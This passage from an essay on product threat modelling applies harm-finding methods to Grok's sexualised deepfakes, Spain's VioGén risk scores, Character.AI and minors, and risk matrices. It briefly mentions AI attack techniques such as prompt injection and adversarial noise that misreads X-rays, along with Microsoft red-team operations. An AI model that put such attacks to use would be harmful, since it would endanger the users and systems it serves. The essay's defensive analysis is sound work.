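Consumer groups had warned about this kind of misuse four months earlier. In August 2025 a coalition asked American regulators to investigate the "spicy" setting of Grok's image and video generator, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Tool* (2025). The setting wasn't available for uploaded photos, but EPIC (2025), a privacy group in the coalition, noted that it could still produce nudes resembling specific people. Once Grok began editing real photos for anyone who asked, the same users could get a closer likeness with less effort. In a letter to regulators in January, Winters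 (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company and rejected the idea that the AI had "gone rogue".

X also had a legal duty to look for such risks, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it.

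The best-known measurement comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. That suggests Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in total, of which roughly 23,000 appear to show children. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. The CCDH also didn't examine the original photos or the requests, or determine who had consented, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. The 3 million may therefore include images of invented people and of users who asked for pictures of themselves. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok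 made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

X first limited the feature to paying users, on 8 or 9 January, so anyone with a subscription could still misuse it. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users (Holyrood, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*). A day later, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

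Later evidence points to a partial improvement. Researchers told WIRED that the new filters seemed to have reduced "undressing" of real people, but WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when users said those people hadn't consented.

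Regulators have investigated but, in the main cases, not yet ruled. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced that it would test X and Grok using its own accounts, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include assessing the risk of such content, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission's investigation of X was still undecided in early December. The law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* summarises a letter in which 35 US state attorneys general objected that xAI had designed some of this behaviour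 as "a feature, not a bug".

In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Its preamble applies the ban to systems intended for this purpose, and to general systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including foreseeable ways around the safeguards. A company selling an image generator in the EU can therefore hardly comply without doing something like an actor-first pass for this one kind of harm.

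According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For adults, it covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. It doesn't cover a picture that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini without her consent, although Grok's users asked for many such pictures. A team that used the ban as its list of failures would therefore miss this use of Grok on X.

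### Can a team learn to think like an attacker?

Foreseeing the Grok images took no technical skill, but other attacks are harder to imagine. Shostack accepts that starting from the attacker works well against a foreign army, which has a known doctrine and weapons that take years to build, but it works less well against loose groups of anonymous hackers. Shostack writes that some people have a talent for thinking like an attacker, but it isn't clear that others can learn to do it reproducibly. Two teams examining the same product might produce very different lists of attacks.

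As a partial remedy, Shostack suggests a small, standard set of anti-personas, which are written descriptions of people who might attack the product. One of the letting agency's might describe a former partner who knows the tenant's date of birth, habits and friends, can't write code, has plenty of time and wants an address. If every team at a company uses the same set, all of them will at least consider this person, though they may still disagree about what the former partner would do with a particular feature. A set of only attackers will also omit the tenant who smells gas, so the agency should write descriptions of well-meaning users too.

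Attack libraries help a team find methods of attack it would not have thought of. MITRE ATLAS, for example, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, such as prompt injection. Shostack acknowledges the need for this kind of knowledge in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), where he writes that he wouldn't expect analysts using STRIDE to discover, without special training, that adding a little noise can make a model misread an X-ray.

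The same post explains why a catalogue entry isn't yet a failure scenario. Microsoft had described the X-ray attack as needing no special privileges, but Shostack sketched a hospital's system and objected that an attacker who altered an image would still need permission to put it back in the clinical records. The team has to place each attack on a diagram of its own system and work out who could carry it out.

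Libraries of attack techniques, such as ATLAS, are less useful for identifying misuse that requires no attack. Microsoft's red team matches its tests to ATLAS techniques where it can, but for its test of gender stereotypes, the only technique it lists is access to the model, which every user has.

Companies can also give the work to specialists. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. For each scenario, the team records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that made them work and the impact. In one operation, it played a scammer and connected a language model to speech software to build a system that could hold a persuasive spoken conversation. The team has also automated part of its work with PyRIT, a free tool that other teams can use to generate variations of a prompt, run known attacks and score the results.

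The review by Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose co-authors include Zunger, supports Shostack's doubt more than it answers it. They say that people must still decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm, and that specialised fields such as medicine need outside experts. The review is evidence that a skilled group can find serious problems, but it doesn't show that an ordinary product team can learn to do the same. It also gives no figures on how many problems the team missed or whether a second team would have found the same ones. A red team also needs something to attack, so it can't replace the actor-first pass, which should begin when the product is still an idea.

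Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing a harmful result first and working back to the ways someone could bring it about, rather than starting with attack strategies, because this makes the findings more likely to matter in practice. A product team can follow that advice in this pass by writing down what each actor wants before discussing methods. For example, "find out where the tenant lives now" is a better first entry than "prompt injection" because it also covers the former partner who simply asks for the address.

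Shostack's objection is therefore strongest for technical attacks. A product team should get help with those from a library and, if it can, from specialists. The objection is weaker for the misuse of ordinary features, where the team mainly needs to know how people treat each other. Zunger recommends a broad team for this reason. The people who decided to make gender public on Google+ were all men. A product manager had raised the problem a few weeks before launch, but the team didn't make fixing it a priority.

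## Starting from the targets: who could be harmed and how they could respond

In the target-first pass, the team asks three questions from Zunger's slides: whom could the software affect, what makes some of these people more vulnerable than others, and what could they do in response? The first question covers many people who never use the product. A child in a rented flat doesn't write to the letting agency, but the agency's mail agent can still harm the child. The agency might begin with these people:

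| Person affected | Uses the agent? | What makes them vulnerable | How they could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant who has left a violent partner | Yes | The partner knows her history and may know her passwords. | She can ask the agency to keep her address secret, if she knows that the agent gives out addresses. |
| A tenant's child with asthma | No | The agent has filed a report of damp as routine. | The child depends on a parent to complain again. |
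| The neighbour downstairs | No | Water is coming through the ceiling, but the agent answers only tenants. | They can phone the office when it opens. |
| A plumber | No | The agent's summary of the job leaves out that the tenant has threatened staff. | They can leave, if they see the danger in time. |
| A rejected applicant | Once | The agent's notes confuse them with someone who owes rent. | They can't dispute a note they have never heard of. |

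The last column often suggests what to add to the product. For example, the agency could give neighbours an emergency number and show applicants the notes it holds on them.

For the second question, a team can use research on people who face unusual risks online. *A Framework for Unifying At-Risk User Research* (Warford, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) reviews 85 papers and identifies ten circumstances that increase the danger across very different groups, including stigma, access to something sensitive, and a relationship with the attacker. Asking about circumstances is more useful than asking about groups, because "Does anyone affected depend on the person who might harm them?" has a definite answer for each feature, while "What about women?" tends to produce general answers.

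### Abusers who have the password

Suppose a tenant who lives with a violent husband emails the agency to ask how she can leave their joint lease. The agent replies promptly and correctly, but her husband knows her email password and reads the reply.

No component has failed. The agent sent the right answer to the tenant's correct address, and the mail service accepted the right password. If the couple share the email account, her partner hasn't broken a rule. A security team that checks the sender's identity will confirm that she is the tenant.

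Such cases are common in domestic abuse. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues studied how abusers use technology, with 89 participants, including survivors and professionals who work with them. Many of the attacks needed little technical skill. The abuser was often a "UI-bound adversary", the paper's term for someone who is logged in and uses the same buttons and menus as any other user. Others installed a ready-made spying app. The researchers conclude that these attacks do great damage because of the relationship between abuser and victim, and that the attacks undermine the assumptions behind most threat models.

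A team that starts from the actors can also identify the husband, if someone thinks of him, but starting from the tenant helps the team see what could happen to her next. The usual advice is to change the password, but he may notice that he is locked out and demand to know why. A login code sent to her phone won't help if he can pick up the phone, and he may see a warning about an unusual login before she does. The team might therefore let tenants say how the agency can safely contact them, and have an employee call before anyone writes to them about leaving a lease.

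### Google+ and gender

Google+ let members share things privately with groups of friends, called "circles", but it showed everyone's gender to strangers, some of whom sent women crude messages. Zunger argues that a social network's first members set its culture, which then determines who joins. In this account, Google spent a fortune starting a network whose culture drove women away, and this hurt the product in the months when the public was forming an opinion of it.

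Asking who was vulnerable would have exposed the problem. Although every member's gender was public, strangers were far more likely to use it to pester women. Asking how those women could respond would have shown that the problem was serious, because a woman who wanted to hide her gender could only give a false one or leave.

In hindsight, this case makes the method look more useful than it would have been, because a product manager had seen the problem before launch without it. The team needed someone to act on the warning. A longer list of failures wouldn't have ensured that, but requiring a plan for each failure might have. The commercial damage is hard to judge. Zunger knew the events at first hand but gives no figures for how many women left, and Google+ was also competing with Facebook, where most people's friends already were.

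### VioGén's risk scores

VioGén, the Spanish risk score for victims of domestic violence, is a much graver case. A police officer answers questions, and the software gives some answers more weight than others. The New York Times (2024) described five possible results: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme risk. Women with higher scores got police patrols, and those at extreme risk could get protection around the clock. Women with lower scores mainly got follow-up calls.

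Zunger's slides state that police accepted more than 95% of the scores. This slightly overstates what officials told The New York Times, which was "about 95%". The figure may also be old, since Eticas (2024), a group that audits algorithms, takes it from a 2014 study. The slides also state that 56% of 98 women who were later killed had been rated at negligible or low risk. This is accurate, as The New York Times counted 55 such women among 98 in reports that a Spanish judicial agency published between 2010 and 2022.

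The scores did carry information, even though 56% of the women killed had been rated negligible or low. In 2024, 83% of active cases had those ratings. If the scores had been unrelated to risk, roughly 83% of the women killed should have had them too. Instead, the 17% of women with higher ratings accounted for 44% of the deaths, so their rate was about four times as high. The comparison is rough because the deaths and the active cases come from different years, and the 98 deaths are fewer than half of the 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007. The interior ministry adds that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. Still, a low score didn't mean that a woman was safe. According to the ministry, about 14% of women rated at low risk reported being harmed again.

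#### What the three questions would have found

A team working from the victim's side would have asked what happens to a woman whose score is too low. Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible, and a judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In what appears to be the same case, del Pozo Pérez (2023) reports that the algorithm rated the risk "low" and officers reduced it to the lowest level without further inquiry. A court found against the state in 2020.

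The slides go too far in suggesting that a low score always had these consequences. Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated at low risk in 2022, got a restraining order within days, but her husband ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that her score meant the police wouldn't act. Her husband killed her seven weeks after her report. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a judge in Málaga says she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with the lowest scores. Nobody has systematically studied how much the scores influence the courts.

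The question about vulnerability leads to the interview, where fear, shame, dependence on the abuser's income or an uncertain immigration status can keep a woman from telling the police everything. The women in the most difficult positions may therefore get scores that are too low. Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. Luz, a woman from a southern village, was afraid and ashamed, and knew some of the officers personally. VioGén repeatedly rated her at low risk. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

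Asking how women could respond reveals a simpler gap, because a woman can't challenge a score she doesn't know about. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, found that only 35% of the women knew their score. Eticas worked with a foundation that supports survivors, so these women may not be typical. The ministry's head of research on gender violence dismissed the audit because it didn't use VioGén's data, although the ministry hadn't accepted Eticas' offer of a free, confidential audit from the inside.

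Asking who is affected draws attention to people who never spoke to an officer, such as a victim's children or women who never go to the police. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a case rated low risk in which the father killed two children, Nerea and Martina, while they were staying with him in September 2018. Of the 990 women killed by a current or former partner between 2007 and 2024, 743 had no VioGén score because nobody had reported the abuse, so a better questionnaire would not have helped them.

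#### Changes since 2024

Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). It has new indicators, recalibrated scores and links to more police, court and prison databases. A new police protocol followed in mid-2025, set out in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). Several of its rules answer the questions above:

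- The bottom level, officially "not appreciated", no longer exists. The ministry acknowledges that the name clashed with reality, since some of these cases led to serious assaults.
- Officers can raise a score but not lower it.
- Officers must tell the victim her level, the main reasons for it and the dangers she faces, and must keep proof that they did.
- Officers agree a personal safety plan with her, which also covers her phone and online accounts.
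- The system alerts the courts when a victim's children may be in danger.

Removing a label doesn't protect anyone by itself, and there is still little evidence on the new system. In March 2026 the Comunidad de Madrid (2026) complained that three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated at low risk. The regional government is run by a party opposed to the one then governing Spain, and four deaths are too few to show whether the scores have improved. Bolaños (2026) reported in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that a specialist prosecutor called VioGén 2 a "good" tool in October, but that the units meant to assess victims were overloaded or didn't yet exist. At the end of November the system held 106,553 active cases, 22 of them at extreme risk, according to Europa Press' *VioGén registra 106.553 casos activos por violencia de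 género* (2026). Borraz (2026) writes in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry is now preparing more risk factors and another protocol after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings.

#### How much the pass could have changed

Zunger says that the designers should have started by asking what could go wrong, and that they would then probably have built a different system. That is plausible for some of the failures. In 2007, someone thinking about the victim could have objected to telling a court that she faced no appreciable risk, or to keeping the score from her. Spain has since changed both practices, without needing a better algorithm.

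The pass is much less likely to have shown the police whom to protect. The designers knew that the scores could be wrong and told officers to overrule them when the evidence called for it, although officers rarely did. About 0.03% of the women who had reported abuse were later killed, so almost every woman with a low score survived, and listing failures could not have identified the few who would be killed. The police could not guard everyone either. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day.

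VioGén should be compared with what the police would have done without it, which was to rely on the experience of whichever officer was on duty. The government says that repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to 15% after 2007. Other things changed in those years, so the fall doesn't prove that the software worked. Zunger acknowledges in the slides that it may have reduced deaths overall. But even a system that helps most women needs a plan for those whose risk it underestimates.

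Lina's case in Benalmádena shows why the plan can't depend on the score alone. In January 2025 she reported that her former partner had threatened her, and VioGén rated her risk as medium, which meant a police follow-up within 30 days. She asked for a restraining order but didn't get one. She also wanted to change her locks. Three weeks later he allegedly let himself in with his own key, and she died in a fire. He was arrested. Like the husband with the password, he already had access. Anyone who asked how Lina could keep him out would have thought of the locks, whatever her score was.

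### Minors on Character.AI

Character.AI is a service on which people hold long conversations with AI characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to one of the characters for months. Other families also sued. Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with the families.

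By then the company had changed the product. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that this affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users. Minors could still use other features, including a new one called Stories, as the Kentucky Attorney General points out in a lawsuit against the company. The suit also alleges that the service lacked parental controls and had poor filters, so children saw material about violence, sexual assault and self-harm without their parents' knowledge.

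A team that starts from the system would look at the filters and ask what happens if one lets something through. That doesn't help much with the concerns the company mentioned in its announcement, about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Starting from the actors doesn't help much either, because a teenager who wants company is using the product as intended.

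Asking who is vulnerable gets closer to the problem. A lonely 14-year-old may come to treat an AI character as a best friend, and a conversation that would be harmless for most adults may then affect them deeply. Asking how the people involved could respond reveals even more. A teenager in distress may not want to give up the character or tell anyone about it, and parents can't step in if they don't know about the conversations. These answers lead to measures that a better filter wouldn't provide, such as limits on long conversations, a way to reach a human, and some form of notice to parents.

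The same questions apply to the remedy. A ban on under-18s works only if the company knows who is under 18. Also, a teenager who relied on a character for comfort had less than four weeks to get used to losing it.

They also apply when the company behind a product fails. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of its users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December the company announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the sale would include user data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. A team that asked at the start who would be affected if the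 company failed could have planned to delete the most private conversations before anyone could bid for them.

Hindsight makes the method look better in this case too. "A lonely teenager becomes attached to a character" is an obvious entry for a product whose appeal is attachment, but a team would have listed it beside lost sleep, bad advice and copied homework. We know which entry to look at because of the deaths. The lawsuits were settled before a court decided whether the chatbot caused the deaths. The company may also have foreseen the danger and accepted it, in which case it lacked the will to act rather than a way of finding failures. The bankruptcy does not prove that safety failures ruined the company, since a startup can run out of money for many reasons.

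### Diverse teams and the people affected

Zunger draws a lesson about hiring from these cases. On The BlueHat Podcast, Zunger argues that nobody can imagine what every affected person's life is like, so the analysis needs a team whose members have lived very different lives and feel free to speak up. The slides go further and say that a team can't do this step without understanding the experience of people unlike itself, which includes their experience of work. Zunger thinks VioGén had plenty of good researchers but too few people who knew how the system would operate in practice. Someone who had worked night shifts at a police station might have warned the researchers about the tired woman who wants to go home.

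The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. The best example, Google+, supports listening to colleagues at least as well as it supports hiring different ones, since somebody did raise the problem. Diversity among employees also has a limit, because even a software company that hires more women can't hire 14-year-olds and is unlikely to employ someone hiding from a husband.

The team has to guess about anyone who isn't in the room, and people are bad at this. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley reported 25 experiments on whether people understand others better when told to take their perspective. The tasks included judging emotions from faces and predicting a spouse's preferences. Most people expected the instruction to help, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that it did. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate overall. It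 led them to rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more reliable.

A product team asked to think like an elderly tenant may write down a stereotype, such as someone confused by email, and miss the retired accountant who is going blind. Tools that prompt a team to name more groups can lengthen the list without improving the team's guesses about each group. Relying on one colleague to speak for all immigrants, or all women, has much the same problem.

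The last experiment also suggests a remedy, since people became more accurate when they talked to the other person. The New York Times's interviews with women about VioGén show what such conversations can add. A team could guess that victims are afraid, but it would be less likely to guess that Luz held back because she knew the officers. Her reason suggests letting women speak to an officer from another town. Victims' groups wanted psychologists or other specialists to lead the questioning, and some wanted every woman to have the right to bring someone she trusts.

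Consultation may also persuade the people in charge. In the 2019 abstract, Zunger complains that decision-makers often haven't grasped what a failure can look like for real people. A manager who has heard Luz's story will find it harder to put off fixing the interview.

But consultation misses people too. The women who are easiest to reach have usually left the abuser and found help, while most of the women killed in Spain had never appeared in police records. Inviting a woman to discuss domestic abuse can endanger her if her husband reads her email. Children usually need a parent's permission to take part, and the parent may be the person they are afraid to tell.

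In these cases, a team can consult people who already work with those at risk, as Freed and colleagues did when they included professionals in their study. The letting agency could ask staff at a local women's shelter to review its list of failures and say what is missing. That might take an afternoon, and no tenant would have to reveal anything.

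## Which failures come first, and when to stop listing them

The letting agency found more than thirty possible failures in the three passes, and it can't work on all of them at once. Most organisations decide which to tackle first by scoring them. As Zunger describes the usual method, a team rates each risk for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings. Starting with the highest score, it decides whether to remove the risk, reduce its impact, pass it on (typically to an insurer) or accept it. It then scores the risk that remains after these decisions and checks the results against limits for each risk and for the total. Many teams plot the ratings on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, impact on the other and a colour for each priority level.

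The method suits insurers, who hold many different risks, can express them all in money and care mainly about the total. Zunger doesn't object to that use, but thinks the method works poorly for people who build and run a product.

### Zunger's four objections

Scoring gives teams a reason to keep quiet about risks, because only the risks they list count against their budget. An employee who points out a week before launch that the agent might reveal a tenant's address makes more work for their colleagues. Zunger thinks these incentives affect even well-meaning people, because companies tend to reward a successful launch more than years of trouble-free operation.

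People are also bad at judging probability. When someone asks how likely a failure is, people often answer that it will never happen, and the discussion ends there. Teams therefore accept rare risks too readily, including some that aren't as rare as they think.

The third objection concerns the multiplication. Suppose the agency scores three failures:

| Failure | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
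| The agent misspells a tenant's name. | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The agent gives a tenant's new address to a violent former partner. | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The agent gives the wrong date for a repair. | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The misspelling and the address have equal scores but need different plans. The agency can correct names automatically by copying them from the tenancy records. But it must prevent the agent from giving out any addresses, and have an employee who knows whom to call if one gets out anyway.

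The wrong date scores almost twice as much as the address, but only because of the scale. Real frequencies and harms vary by factors of thousands, so suppose each step on either scale stands for a tenfold increase. All three failures then have the same expected harm, because every step down in likelihood comes with a step up in impact. Multiplying the ratings makes the middle one look worst. Zunger says most of these risks need a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps stand for equal multiples, and that rare catastrophes otherwise score too low.

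A better scale doesn't help if nobody knows the probability. If a leak would cost the agency £10 million, and its annual probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is between £100 and £10,000 a year. That range is too wide for the agency to decide whether engineering work to prevent the leak is worth paying for. Zunger calls the product of a very big number and a very small one "statistical noise".

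The last objection is that rare events become routine in a large product. Zunger quotes a colleague at Google, Andreas Schou, who said that something that affects one person in a million once a year happens there six times a day. That is 2,190 cases a year, which implies about 2.2 billion users. At the same rate, a letting agency with 2,000 tenants would see one case every 500 years on average.

ChatGPT is close to that size. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, although OpenAI described conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare". If ChatGPT had handled 99% of those people well, 12,000 a week would still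 have received a bad reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Even an 80% cut would leave 2,400 of the 12,000. Weekly users have since grown by half, to 1.2 billion, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a news report. If the failure rate stayed the same, that growth alone would increase the number of bad replies by half.

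A company can't sensibly "accept" or insure against something that happens every day. It needs a routine for dealing with it.

### Estimating frequency and putting impact first

Zunger tells teams to estimate how often a failure will happen instead of how likely it is. People tend to move on when they hear that a failure is "unlikely", but they ask who will deal with it when they hear "about once every two months". To estimate frequency, they also have to take the number of users into account. Frequency estimates help less with very rare failures, because "once in 500 years" is as much of a guess as "0.2% a year". For common failures, the team can soon replace its guess with a count from the logs.

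Under Zunger's 2022 rule, the rarer a failure is, the more manual and laborious the plan for it can be. The rule determines what sort of plan to write, but not which plan to write first. Microsoft added an order in its February 2026 guidance, which sets priority by impact and uses likelihood to shape the response. A rare but severe failure comes near the top of the list, and staff may be able to handle it case by case. Frequent failures need automatic controls. The letting agency would start with the address and leave the misspelled names until last.

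When someone calls a severe risk "unlikely", Microsoft treats that as a reason to look more closely. It also advises teams to decide what the system must never do, whatever the benefit. If the agency decides that the agent must never give out an address, it doesn't have to estimate how often a violent partner will ask for one.

Putting impact first can neglect small harms that add up. Suppose the agent ranks complaints in poor English below fluent ones, so that some tenants always wait an extra day for repairs. No single delay is severe, so the agency might never get to this failure. The team can correct for this by judging the total impact on everyone over a year, but then it is multiplying harm by frequency again.

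Microsoft itself still uses likelihood to set priorities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in the same month as the guidance, covers dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. Under it, the company considers both the severity and the likelihood of a scenario when deciding what to test.

### Better numbers or none?

Researchers have also criticised risk matrices, for different reasons. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and two people using it may rate the same risks in opposite ways.

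Cox shows that a risk matrix can rank hazards worse than chance when the more severe hazards are rarer. Suppose a matrix has only two levels, low and high, for both frequency and severity. Each scale runs from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it as a low risk. One with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it as medium. But the expected harm, severity times frequency, is 0.14 for the low risk and 0.035 for the medium one. In this example, the matrix gets every comparison between a low and a medium risk the wrong way round.

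The pattern is probably common, since safety work tends to make severe hazards rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for Cox's problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, and the risks that the matrix rated as low differed by a factor of up to 1,000. Yet every infection rated medium was a greater risk than every infection rated low. They found errors of Cox's kind only after adding artificial data points. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. The test was small, and none of the twelve infections was in the two highest categories, where mistakes would matter most.

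Cox judges a matrix by how well it reproduces frequency times severity, which is a reason to measure that product more accurately, whereas Zunger wants engineers to stop relying on it. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which builds on Cox and on the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard, recommends replacing the 1-to-5 ratings with ranges in real units and probability distributions. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method from computer security, similarly estimates how often a loss will occur and how much it will cost. For example, the letting agency might expect its agent to issue between 2 and 20 mistaken refunds a year, costing £50 to £400 each. The yearly total is then between £100 and £8,000, and a manager can see how uncertain it is, which a score of 9 would not show.

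*On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late blog, 2009) points out that even simple scoring models can beat intuition if their users compare the predictions with what happens, but that many organisations never make that comparison.

Matrices have practical advantages too. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) finds them effective for quick results in a workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend matrices to companies that are trying to build AI as capable as people, and suggest giving impact more weight than likelihood. They add that the ratings depend on how finely a team divides its risks. If the letting agency splits "reveals a tenant's details" into ten separate failures, one for each kind of detail, each looks rarer and less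 serious. Dividing risks this way can distort estimates of frequency too.

#### Minutes lost per year

Zunger's approach comes from site reliability engineering, but some reliability engineers at Google took the opposite approach. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Brown (2018) agrees that human intuition about risk is unreliable, and adds that dealing with every risk would take far more time than any team has. Brown concludes that teams need to rank risks numerically.

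In Brown's blog post of the same name, the engineers first try a risk matrix. Customers found it easy to understand, but most risks ended up in the "common, damaging" cell, and it wasn't clear whether a rare catastrophe should come before a frequent nuisance. The engineers then switched to the time each risk would cost:

Minutes lost per year = (minutes to detect + minutes to repair) × (365.25 ÷ days between failures) × share of users affected

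Suppose a service is meant to work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 526 minutes of failure a year. A faulty update every 90 days that takes 40 minutes to find and fix, and affects half the users, uses 81 of those minutes. A fire once in 20 years that shuts everyone out for two days uses an average of 144 minutes a year. Brown's team typically calls a risk unacceptable if it uses more than 25% of the allowance by itself, which here is about 131 minutes, so only the fire is over the limit.

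So multiplication doesn't always hide catastrophes, and much of the harm that Zunger attributes to it comes from the five-point scale. But the result still depends on a guess about how often the fire happens. If it happens once in 200 years, the average loss is only 14 minutes a year. Brown warns that the estimates often rest on intuition and advises aiming only for the right order of magnitude. Brown also tells teams not to schedule work straight from the ranking, because they have to consider what each fix would cost.

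The calculation works because every failure is measured in the same unit, minutes of lost service. A violent man getting someone's address, a wrongful eviction and a misspelled name have no common unit. The agency could put a price on each, but the ranking would then depend largely on the prices it chose. A new AI product also lacks the records of past failures that an established service can use.

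### Dividing a limited budget

A team of three engineers told not to ignore any failure still has to decide what to do this month. The safeguards also have drawbacks, which Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists as extra complexity and development work, slower responses, and staff time for logs, reviews and approvals.

On The BlueHat Podcast, Zunger compares the running cost of handling failures with the cost of redesign. The team works out the total cost of managing the failures that remain after its preventive measures. If that cost is too high, the team changes the product so that the expensive failures happen less often.

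Suppose the letting agency's agent attaches the wrong lease to 20 emails a day, and an employee needs 15 minutes to sort out each one, or five hours a day in total. If an engineer could prevent the mistake with three weeks' work, or 120 hours, the agency would recover that time in 24 working days. If the mistake happened only once a month, it would take 40 years, so the agency should let the employee deal with it.

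The running cost is the number of cases multiplied by the cost of each, so Zunger's answer uses multiplication again. This is reasonable for a frequent failure, because the team can count the cases and time the work. Some common failures remain expensive because each case needs human judgement, and Zunger puts many privacy and abuse problems in that group.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the builder's costs can be much smaller than the harm to the victim. If the agent gives a tenant's address to her former partner, an employee might spend an afternoon on phone calls and a report, while the tenant may have to move again or may be killed. If the agency compared only running costs, it would fix the leases first. It should use Microsoft's rule to pick out the severe failures and Zunger's comparison for the rest.

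Requiring a plan for every failure can also discourage people from raising new ones, since each one they add to the list creates work. Zunger's method reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The plan for a rare failure can be a page of instructions, and a colleague who asks "how do we deal with this?" is less threatening than one who wants to stop the launch.

### One data centre, one city, two cities

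Zunger was the technical lead of BS2, the storage system that Google sells as Google Cloud Storage and also uses for Gmail attachments and photos. It stores copies of each file in several data centres, and customers decide how many copies to keep. A "2+1" rule, for example, means at least two copies on disk and one on tape. The team worked through the system's failures from the smallest to the largest.

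Other Google systems already handled the loss of a disk, a computer or a row of machines, so the list began with the loss of one data centre. Planned maintenance took a data centre offline every few months. In an emergency such as a regional power shortage, the team might get an hour's warning. In both cases, the system sent requests elsewhere, and the data centre copied any new files that existed nowhere else before it went offline.

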